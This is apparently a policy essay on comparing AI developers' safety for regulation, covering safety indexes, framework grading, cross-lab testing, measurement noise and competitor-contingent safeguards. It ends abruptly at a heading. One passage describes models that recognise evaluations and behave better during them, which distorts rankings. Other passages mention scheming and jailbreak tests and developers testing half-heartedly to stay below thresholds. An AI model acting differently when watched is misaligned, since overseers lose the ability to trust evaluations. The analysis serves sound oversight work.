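| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 0.62 | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | F | F |
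| Mistral | – | 0.33 | F | F |

Existential safety, the domain closest to catastrophic risk, covers a company's plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. No company scored above a D+ in this domain in the Future of Life Institute's table, although the institute's text gives the upper limit as C-. The overall score gives existential safety the same weight as information sharing, where Anthropic earned a B+. A high grade for information sharing can therefore offset a low one for existential safety, much as efficient air conditioners offset inefficient ones in a Japanese manufacturer's average.

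The reviewers depend on what companies choose to publish, so they often can't tell a careless company from a secretive one. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai returned the latest survey, but for the first time xAI did not, so part of the fall in its grade may reflect missing evidence. The institute lets reviewers weight the indicators as they see fit and keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't work out how much the reviewers disagreed.

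A peer benchmark based on these scores would also depend on which companies it included. The seven companies in both editions averaged 1.40 in 2025 and 1.47 in 2026. Including Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, which were not in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 edition, lowers the 2026 average to 1.27. A regulator that added them to the comparator group would have made the standard easier to meet in a year when most of the original companies improved.

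### Grading the promises

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, graded only what companies have committed to in writing. They marked the safety frameworks that twelve companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, what it does about them and who is responsible.

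Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. Under a top-runner rule, every company would have to reach 34 per cent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" by combining the highest mark any company received on each criterion. A company that adopted every leading practice among its peers would score 54 per cent, triple the median. One company could probably adopt most of these practices, because many are procedures that don't depend on new technology.

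The gap between the ceiling and the median was widest for governance, at 75 against 20 per cent, and narrowest for risk analysis, at 39 against 17. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can copy governance from older industries but must still invent much of the risk analysis. This limits peer comparison, because even if every company adopted its peers' best methods for analysing risk, all would still fall far short of the standard that SaferAI took from other dangerous industries.

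Companies earn marks for clear commitments, even poor ones. A company could score well for setting a danger threshold that is too high to catch anything. Companies also break their commitments. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without the documentation it had promised. Vague phrases such as "may consider" lowered a company's score, so a company could raise it by rewriting a few sentences. In California, however, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which gives it a reason to keep the wording vague.

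Different graders also put the same companies in different orders. Meta scored 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 in the SaferAI study, whereas AI Lab Watch, another scoring project, gave Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20. The Future of Life Institute also ranks Google DeepMind higher. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their narrower focus on written commitments. A regulator that penalised the lower-ranked company would be choosing which one to punish when it chose the measure. (Third place went to G42, an Emirati company that SaferAI had helped to write its framework, as the study discloses.)

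### When rivals test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. Each relaxed some of the external filters that would have blocked the tests. OpenAI (2025) compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models. The Claude models were best at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but they resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. Sonnet 4 and o3 did best overall on tests of scheming.

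The Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of factual questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more answers. Someone looking up a medical fact might prefer a refusal to a made-up answer, and someone drafting a story might not care, so there is no single way to say which model is safer.

Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that o3 was the most robust of OpenAI's models in Anthropic's half of the exercise. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI* quotes the Anthropic team describing the science of such evaluations as "new and far from mature".

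OpenAI warned that it was not attempting like-for-like comparisons or estimating how often problems occur in real use. Human testers had written some of the conversations by probing OpenAI's own models for weaknesses, so replaying them on Claude shows whether it shares those weaknesses, but not whether it has others. In one jailbreak test, the Claude models seemed to do worse than o3, but they did about as well once OpenAI allowed for the automatic grader's mistakes.

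Despite these flaws, a rival's tests are harder to prepare for than a company's own. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reports that the two companies later came close to such a deal. They are also expanding their work with outside evaluators, but *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

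### Noise in a small group

The five imaginary developers from the first section, with true safety scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, show how much measurement error matters. Let each measured score be off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average of four developers then has a standard error of

0.1 / √4 = 0.05

The regulator cares about the gap between one developer and that average, and the developer's own score is noisy too. The standard error of the gap is

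√(0.1² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.11

so a gap has to exceed about 0.22 before the regulator can be 95 per cent confident that it is real. Developers A and E, which are 0.25 from their peers' average, just pass that test. B and D, at 0.125, do not, and a payment or fine for either would depend largely on luck.

Adding comparators would not reduce the noise in the developer's own score. With 99 peers, the standard error of the average would fall to 0.01, but that of the gap would still be 0.10. Ranking doesn't solve this either. E is truly less safe than D, but its measured score would be higher than D's about a quarter of the time. E would then avoid the penalty for coming last, as hospitals near Medicare's cut-off can do by chance.

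A regulator can reduce sampling noise by running more tests. On AILuminate's 12,000 prompts, a chatbot that breaks the rules 1 per cent of the time would nearly always have a measured rate between 0.8 and 1.2 per cent if the evaluators made no mistakes. But running more prompts doesn't correct an evaluator's bias or resolve disagreements between experts about what a framework means.

Another problem with a small group is that one member's result can move everyone else's benchmark. xAI's score on the AI Safety Index fell by 0.58 in a year. In a group of five companies that included xAI, that fall alone would have lowered the benchmark for each of the other four by about 0.15, almost as much as OpenAI's improvement that year.

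Noise matters much less when the differences are large. Almost no plausible error could erase the hundredfold gap FAR.AI found between the weakest and strongest safeguards, but a small error could erase the one-percentage-point gap between Meta and Google DeepMind in the SaferAI study. With today's measures, a regulator could defend a rule aimed at a developer far behind the rest much more easily than a payment that varied with every small difference.

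### Different products and heavier cars

Developers' products differ in other ways besides whether their weights are public. One company may sell a chatbot with filters, while another may sell an agent that runs commands on a customer's computers. Their models also differ in capability, and a weak model can be safe with few safeguards. A fair comparison would have to adjust for these differences, perhaps by setting separate targets for different levels of capability, as the Top Runner programme does for different sizes of appliance.

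Japan's fuel-economy rules for cars show what can go wrong. The targets became easier in steps as a car's weight increased. Under the targets for 2010, a petrol car weighing 1,265 kilograms had to travel 16.0 kilometres per litre, and one weighing 1,266 kilograms only 13.0. *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee, 2018) found far more cars just above these weight thresholds than a smooth spread of weights would produce. It estimated that the rules had led carmakers to make about 10 per cent of cars heavier, by 110 kilograms on average. The extra weight burned more fuel and made the cars more dangerous to others in a crash.

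An AI developer could do something similar if more capable models faced tougher targets. It might hold back a few abilities, which would do no harm, or it might test the model less thoroughly and report that it fell below the threshold. Evidence of what a model can do often comes from the developer's own tests, and a half-hearted test finds less. The AI Safety Index has an indicator for how openly companies disclose their methods for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities, but disclosure doesn't prove that a company tried hard.

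Companies can also cheat. In April 2016, Mitsubishi Motors admitted that it had overstated the fuel economy of 625,000 minicars, including 468,000 built for Nissan. Official testers ran the cars on rollers and relied on the manufacturer to tell them how much air and tyre resistance to simulate. Mitsubishi gave them figures that were too low, which made the cars look 5 to 10 per cent more efficient than they were. Its managers had raised their internal target five times, from 26.4 to 29.2 kilometres per litre, to keep up with competitors. Since 1991, the company had also used a test method that broke Japanese rules. The officials did not notice, but Nissan did when it tested the cars itself.

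AI testers also rely on the developer for information such as which version of a model they are testing and which filters are on. When testers reach a model through the company's own servers, the company can add safeguards, and testers may not know whether ordinary customers get the same ones. Testers or a rival company could check by buying access anonymously and repeating some of the tests. This would work for a chatbot's refusals, but not for weight security or for models that a company uses only internally.

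### When the test stops measuring safety

Developers can raise their scores without cheating and still have models that are no safer. If a benchmark's prompts are public, a company can train its model to refuse them without making it any better at refusing similar requests. MLCommons therefore keeps its official prompts private. It also keeps the details of its evaluators secret, because a company could use them to filter its chatbot's answers and get a perfect score without being perfectly safe. FAR.AI held back some of its attacks when it published its leaderboard. Secrecy protects the tests, but it also makes it harder for companies to challenge bad grades and for outside researchers to find mistakes. That would be a serious drawback if a regulator attached penalties to the results.

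A model may also recognise a test without its developer's help. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of behavioural tests. Schoen works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and Nitishinskaya works at OpenAI.

If models behave better when they recognise a test, a comparison could rank developers in the wrong order. For example, if one developer's model misbehaves in 2 per cent of realistic situations but recognises 80 per cent of tests and behaves perfectly in those, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.4 per cent. If a second developer's model misbehaves in 1 per cent of situations and recognises only 20 per cent of tests, its measured rate is 0.8 per cent. The first model would appear half as likely to misbehave as the second,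 when it is actually twice as likely. Repeating the tests would reduce the margin of error but would not correct the ranking.

Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, or check a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, although it may suspect one without writing that down. They could also compare test results with records of what the model does for ordinary customers. Developers hold those records, so a regulator would need a legal right to see them and a way to protect customers' privacy.

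## Whether being compared makes developers compete on safety

A safety score, however accurate, won't change what developers do unless they care how they rank. People who expect a "race to the top" think developers do care, even when no regulator attaches financial rewards or penalties to the result. Anthropic has done the most to popularise the idea. Anthropic (2026) says that when it published its own safety framework, it hoped other companies would introduce similar ones, and that these might become industry standards or shape laws.

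### The case for a race to the top

The argument is that a developer that is both highly capable and visibly careful pushes its rivals to take safety more seriously. Customers who need a dependable model buy from it. Researchers who worry about the technology prefer to work there, so rivals hiring from the same small pool have to respond. Lawmakers looking for a workable rule copy what the company already does. Rivals also find it harder to justify lacking a safeguard, because officials and journalists can ask why a competitor already uses it and they don't. Stelling and colleagues add that companies often respond to public grading, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators.

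Customers put pressure on developers over only some of the risks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, acknowledges in *Don't rely on a "race to the top"* (2025) that customers get upset when they can't trust a model, and that once one company fixes such a problem, its rivals have to hurry to catch up. But customers notice only the failures that affect them. Someone who uses a chatbot for office work will notice that it flatters them or makes things up, but can't tell whether the model's weights are easy to steal.

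### How safety frameworks spread

Safety frameworks are the best test of the idea so far, because Anthropic published the first one and the dates of many others are known.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its framework |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes one |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies promise at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks by February 2025 |
| August 2024 | Three companies have frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
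| February 2025 | The Seoul deadline arrives, and Meta publishes a framework |
| March 2025 | Twelve companies have frameworks |
| December 2025 | The same twelve have them |

The dates for Anthropic and OpenAI come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) and OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025). The later counts come from METR (2025) and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), both by METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models.

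Anthropic credits its framework with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones within a few months. It may well have helped, but METR had introduced the concept earlier in 2023, so those companies may have been responding to the same proposal as Anthropic rather than to a rival. The other nine companies published theirs between August 2024 and March 2025, around a deadline they had promised governments they would meet. According to a civil-society tracker cited in the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), six of the sixteen companies had fully met the Seoul commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short.

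Adler notes that Meta took 17 months to follow Anthropic, which he considers slow for a race. He distinguishes between pressuring developers to be safer and making sure that nobody acts unsafely. Making sure of that requires every relevant developer to adopt good enough practices, so he wants legal minimum standards as well as competition. Meta's delay is more relevant than OpenAI's, which was only three months, because a catastrophe could come from the slowest company.

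The less demanding parts of the frameworks also spread further than the more demanding ones. METR found that all twelve frameworks described safeguards for releasing a model and a process for updating the framework. Only eight gave conditions for halting development, and seven committed to tests that try to bring out a model's full abilities. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk, and that most companies scored zero on this. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that found a similar pattern in earlier voluntary commitments, with companies doing best on measures such as watermarking AI-made content and worst on securing model weights.

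The race to the top has most clearly succeeded in influencing lawmakers. California, New York and the European Union now require large developers to publish frameworks, and Anthropic says that its policy and others like it helped inform the early rules. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), five leading companies, including Meta and xAI, published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, though some still lacked numerical thresholds or truly independent audits. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law, argues that the market puts careful companies at a disadvantage and that legal minimums can prevent this, as they did for cybersecurity in New York.

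### Why a leader might hold back

A developer's good results may raise its own future target. This ratchet effect apparently led Japanese television makers to delay their best sets. Faure-Grimaud and Reiche (2003), in *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation*, found that comparing firms can remove this effect, at least in theory.

They model two firms whose costs are either low or high and tend to match, and a regulator that cannot make promises beyond the current period. If a low-cost firm admits its costs, the regulator pays it only those costs from then on, whereas by claiming high costs it can keep the difference in every future period. The regulator prevents this by testing any claim of high costs once, in the first period, with a bonus and fine that depend on the other firm's report, of the kind Armstrong and Sappington describe.

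Suppose a low-cost firm gains 1 in each of five periods by falsely claiming high costs, interest is zero, and the firms' costs match 70 per cent of the time. A bonus of 3.75 and a fine of 8.75 are then enough to deter the lie. An honest high-cost firm breaks even on average in the test, while a low-cost firm that lies loses 5 on average, which cancels its gain of 5 over the five periods. The fine has to grow with the number of periods because a longer relationship makes the lie more valuable. If the regulator and the firms can sign a long-term contract, the regulator can instead test the claim in every period, with a fine of 1.75 each time.

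Comparison is effective against firms that hide what they can already do. But AI developers also need to find safeguards that nobody has yet, and comparison can make that harder. Sobel (1999), in *A Reexamination of Yardstick Competition*, showed that yardstick competition may discourage investment that would make efficient operation possible, and that it can be best to limit what the regulator knows. Faure-Grimaud and Reiche explain the problem, which Dalen (1998) also analysed. If the regulator hasn't committed to its terms before a firm invests, it will later use the comparison to take the whole gain from the investment. The firm expects this, so it invests less.

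I think discouraging investment is the more serious problem for AI. A developer has to expect some lasting advantage before it spends two years researching models that deceive their testers. A regulator could promise that, for a fixed period, an improvement won't raise the developer's own target, much as the Clean Air Act leaves recently improved plants out of its average.

Companies can also create a ratchet for themselves. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level of ability could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, report that the company saw this as a reason not to make such declarations and cited it when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The new version commits Anthropic to a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if there is strong evidence that they work better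 and the cost is similar. That resembles a voluntary top-runner standard, though Anthropic judges for itself whether the conditions apply. (The new version also makes some of its stronger safeguards depend on what rivals do.)

A leader may also want a stricter legal standard because it already meets the standard, while its rivals would have to spend a great deal to do so. Anthropic's influence on framework laws fits the race to the top exactly, but it would look the same if the company had wanted to raise its rivals' costs. Whatever the motive, the public benefits only if the required practice reduces risk. A leader has little reason to propose a rule that it would find hard to meet, even if that rule would prevent more harm.

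### Why a laggard might give up

A prize for being the safest gives little incentive to a developer that is very unlikely to win. The five imaginary developers have true safety scores from 0.5 to 0.9, and each measured score again has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. If B improves from 0.8 to 0.9, its chance of scoring above A rises from 24 to 50 per cent. If E improves by the same amount, from 0.5 to 0.6, its chance of scoring above A rises from about 0.2 to 1.7 per cent. E might reasonably spend the money on making its models more capable instead.

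In a race for capability, falling behind may also push a developer to take risks. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants and had each choose repeatedly between Safe and Unsafe development. Unsafe moved a player forward one and a half steps instead of one and gave a higher immediate payoff. Each Unsafe choice also raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied the race, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. Each game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round.

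The experiment supported neither of its main preregistered predictions. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent, and a separate measure of their attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants and found that the opponent's behaviour was the most reliable predictor. In one version of the analysis, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just done so.

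The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Being ahead made players less likely to choose Unsafe if both had just played Safe, but the effect was barely significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point slightly the other way. Participants also had no reward for being the safer player and could harm only themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how developers would respond to a safety ranking. It does suggest that careless behaviour spreads between rivals. Careful behaviour may spread too, since players were more likely to switch to Safe after an opponent had played Safe. This is modest support for a race to the top.

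### The prize for being first

Any reward for safety competes with the reward for reaching the next level of capability first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three equal labs racing from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use for capability research. Going more slowly usually lowers the risk, because safety research has more time to catch up before each new level.

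A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three, but each lab considers only its own loss, so it counts only a third of the danger its speed adds. Half of the industry's eventual value is a commercial prize that an earlier lab is more likely to win. A one-month head start raises a lab's odds against a rival by about 8 per cent, and a one-year head start multiplies them by 2.5.

| Case | Computing power spent on capability research (%) | Time to finish (months) | Chance of catastrophe (%) |
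|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50 | 18 | 75 |
| Three labs, prize does not depend on speed | 0.33 | 55 | 12 |
| One share for all labs, chosen to maximise their joint value | 0.06 | 69 | 6 |

The first row contains Gan's assumptions, not results. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose to spend half their computing power on research. The model therefore shows how strong the attraction of being first would have to be to explain such a race. In another version, racing carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, which a common rule lowers to 4 per cent. The contest explains less of the difference in that version.

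In the main version, one careful lab reduces the risk only slightly. If it cuts its capability research to the share that a common rule would set, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. That is about a quarter of the reduction that the same restraint by all three would bring. Requiring every lab to use 25 per cent of its computing power for safety, instead of 5, lowers the chance to 54 per cent, but the labs increase their capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, which offsets part of the gain.

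Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord calls for each company to have internal safety controls and an external auditor, among other things, but it is voluntary and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan concludes that the accord could lower risk by increasing safety effort but wouldn't slow the race.

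The model has no prize for safety, so it can't directly test whether developers would race to the top. It also leaves out customers, who might prefer a safer developer. But it shows why copying a rival's safety framework, which takes little time, may be much easier than copying its restraint.

### Where a legal minimum can backfire

Adler and Bores both want a legal minimum for safety, but its effect depends on which companies it covers. For many AI products, one company makes a general model and another adapts it for a use such as medicine or law. Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, found that a weak minimum that applies only to the second company can make the finished product less safe.

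In a simplified version of their model, customers pay 2 for each unit of safety in the finished product, the model maker and the specialist split the revenue equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.5, so the product reaches 1 and each company earns 0.75. If the law requires the finished product to reach 0.9, the model maker can add nothing and leave the specialist to reach 0.9 alone, because the specialist still earns slightly more by complying than by leaving the market. The model maker's profit rises to 0.9, and safety falls from 1 to 0.9.

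A stronger rule for both companies can leave everyone better off. If the model maker must add at least 0.6 and the finished product must reach 1.2, each company adds 0.6 and earns 0.84. The rule binds both companies to contributions that neither could have relied on the other to make voluntarily. In a more detailed example with one model maker and three specialists, Laufer and colleagues found that regulating only the specialists made two of the three products less safe.

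The result applies to companies in a supply chain, so it is little evidence of how direct rivals such as OpenAI and Google would behave. But a similar problem could arise with relative benchmarks that compare only finished products. A benchmark set at the average is lower than what the best products already achieve, so the developers of the models behind those products might do less safety work and leave the rest to their customers.

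### Paying for safety above a minimum

A minimum safety standard gives a company no reason to go beyond it. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes adding a contest. The regulator sets the minimum and rejects any model below it. It then pairs the accepted models at random and gives the safer model in each pair an extra reward, such as a tax credit or faster approval. Both companies may release their models.

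Economists call this an all-pay auction because the losing companies also spend money on safety. Suppose two companies would meet the minimum anyway, and the reward is worth between nothing and $100 million to each, with every amount equally likely. In the usual solution, a company that values the reward at $80 million spends $32 million on safety beyond the minimum, while one that values it at $40 million spends $8 million. No company spends more than half of what the reward is worth to it, so a small reward leads to little extra spending on safety.

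Bornstein and colleagues found in tests that the mechanism raised compliance by 20 per cent and participation by 15 per cent compared with a minimum standard alone. They assume that a single score captures safety, that more spending always raises the score, and that companies and the regulator test models on the same kind of data. Each assumption is doubtful for catastrophic risk. Pairing companies at random also causes problems when there are few of them. Among the five imaginary developers, if scores were measured perfectly, B would beat anyone but A, and E would never win, so E would have no reason to do more than the minimum.

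The paper's current version also discusses newer models, including the one by Laufer and colleagues. Two others from 2025, by Qiu and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues, examine how rules about publishing AI models affect the companies that build on them. They cover who should face which rule, but not how to reward a developer for exceeding it.

### Rewards large enough to matter

Gan's figures give a rough idea of how large a reward for slowing down would have to be. At the racing pace, arriving a month earlier raises a lab's expected value by about 2.5 per cent because it improves the lab's odds of winning the prize. To offset this, a regulator would have to pay the lab the same amount for each month it held back, or $12.5 billion a month for a developer that expects to be worth $500 billion. In Gan's version with a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, the gain is about 0.3 per cent, or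 $1.6 billion a month. California's maximum fine of $1 million for breaking a safety framework and the $10,000 tax credit that Bornstein and colleagues give as an example are both far smaller.

Many safeguards take much less than a month, and a modest reward or a bad headline may be enough to get developers to adopt them. This fits what happened with the frameworks, where companies readily copied a process for updating a document but were slower to promise to stop development. Publishing a ranking is probably worthwhile for these quick improvements alone.

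Time may be a better reward than money for expensive safeguards. In Gan's model, the prize depends only on the differences between the labs' arrival dates, so making a less safe developer wait a month helps its rivals as much as letting them release a month early. The delay doesn't require anyone to move faster or the regulator to pay anything. Drug regulators already reward companies with time by reviewing important medicines sooner.

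The regulator would need the power to delay a release, and a safety score reliable enough to justify a decision worth billions. Today's scores could be reliable enough only when one developer is far behind the others. A delay also works only if a developer has to release a model to win the prize. A developer that can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research would lose some sales while it waited but could keep racing. The regulator would then have to limit development itself, which Gan's common rule does by setting the same research share for every lab. That rule doesn't need a safety ranking, but someone would have to check how each lab uses its computing power.

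## When a rival's weaker safeguards lower the bar

Several AI companies have frameworks that let them relax a safeguard if a rival's model lacks it, so comparison with rivals can lower safety as well as raise it. The companies justify this by marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a stated baseline. If the baseline is a world where a rival's dangerous model is already available, another dangerous model may seem to add little risk.

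Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) explicitly or implicitly consider competitors' models when judging risk.

### What the frameworks allow

OpenAI's clause, from April 2025, is the most specific. If another developer builds or releases a system with abilities that OpenAI rates High or Critical, without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires for that kind of ability. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are. Outsiders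 could check the announcement and perhaps the comparison, but OpenAI alone decides what counts as a meaningful increase in risk.

Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It removed that line in September 2025 but kept similar reasoning about security. It may still lower the protection of a model's weights if the model can do little that less secure public models can't.

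Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a model reaches the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. Read literally, if two companies released equally dangerous models, neither would be critical, because criminals could use the other one. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

Microsoft considers how much a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models, and Amazon asks whether a model gives more help than public research or existing tools such as internet search. A rival's release could change the result of either test, though neither company says it will lower a safeguard.

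The law doesn't settle whether companies may do this. According to Williams and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to let a company compare its security risks with those of open models, but the code is less clear about other safety risks.

### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic used to promise that it would not train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did, but the promise always had an exception. Under the very narrow 2023 version, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for a global catastrophe, but only after consulting governments. From October 2024 it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic would then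 have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic dropped the general promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in February 2026. Version 3.4 (2026), in force since July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. An appendix adds three competitor-contingent commitments, whose strength depends on what rival developers do.

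| Situation | Evidence required | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay AI development and deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | It has a "highly capable" model or will have one imminently, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of its industry-wide recommendations | Yes, as needed, unless it stops believing that it has a significant lead |
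| Competitors are safe | Strong evidence that all competitors that have such a model, or soon will, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained | To meet or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk with its own highly capable models, as far as it can tell | Yes, as needed, until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement on Anthropic's equivalent for the risks it prioritises, and that Anthropic could adopt it for similar or less effort or cost | To make a significant effort to meet or exceed that standard | Not necessarily |

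A model is "highly capable" if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. The threshold is crossed if AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress runs at double its normal pace, probably because of automation. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain, double the pace means a gain of about 81-fold in a year.

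Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models, but had not yet decided what followed from this. Neither promise to delay seems likely to apply soon, and a single careless competitor at the frontier is enough to stop both from applying. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so clear evidence of a lead would be hard to find. Evidence that every close competitor is safe would be harder still, since the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave all the companies low grades for their plans to control such systems.

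Anthropic could still hold back, and its policy says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover. If it decides that the industry's total risk is high but goes ahead partly because its own share is small, its published risk report must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it did to encourage regulation. If the small-share argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Normally the chief executive and one other officer decide. These rules don't limit the risk, but they make it harder for Anthropic to use the argument without scrutiny.

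### The companies' case

Anthropic gives the fullest justification, arguing that the total risk from AI depends on every developer. If one company pauses to install safeguards while the others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the company that paused loses its ability to do safety research. OpenAI defends its own clause on similar grounds, saying that a reckless rival raises the risk to everyone and limits how much OpenAI's safeguards can achieve. Google DeepMind considers some measures much less valuable to society unless the whole field adopts them. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

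This is partly right, because a filter on one model prevents less harm if another, free model will already explain how to make a poison. Williams and colleagues call marginal risk a sensible approach in general but object to using competitors as the baseline.

The argument justifies refusing to pause alone much better than it justifies weakening safeguards. A company that stopped training for a year could lose the customers who pay for its safety research. A filter on questions about weapons costs some money and annoys some legitimate users, but the company can still compete. Anthropic's rewrite was mainly about pausing, whereas OpenAI's clause is about the safeguards themselves, so the case for one doesn't automatically support the other. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while careless ones continue, had not yet arisen.

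Anthropic has since slowed down on its own. It delayed the first main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights and improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). It also plans to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. Lotz reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. The delay shows that a leading company can slow down a little without waiting for its rivals, but it is poor evidence about whether one could delay for six months. Amodei still regards a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

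### Three judgements, all difficult

Williams and colleagues identified three things a company must do to relax a safeguard without making the world more dangerous. They found that no framework explains how to do any of them.

The company must establish that the rival's model has crossed a danger threshold. Companies find this difficult even with their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with extra protections while it was still working out whether the model needed them. The threshold for automated research is no easier to judge. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration in AI progress at less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner, the evaluator METR reviewed the unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's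 models had plausibly crossed the threshold by mid-July, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. If a company and an evaluator with confidential data can't settle the question, a company judging a rival's model from press releases and published test scores has little chance of doing so.

The developer must also establish that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Developers keep some protections secret, and a tester who sees only a model's answers may miss measures taken before release. Two companies can use different techniques and get equally good results. A company may also overrate its own safeguards and underrate a competitor's, especially when the comparison would save it money.

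Finally, the company must show that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. To do this, it has to decide how large an increase is meaningful and which safeguards it could weaken without exceeding that. If a company made each of the three judgements correctly 80% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all three right only about half the time. Some mistakes would be harmless, but a company looking for a reason to cut costs would tend to make the harmful ones.

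### When a second unsafe model adds risk

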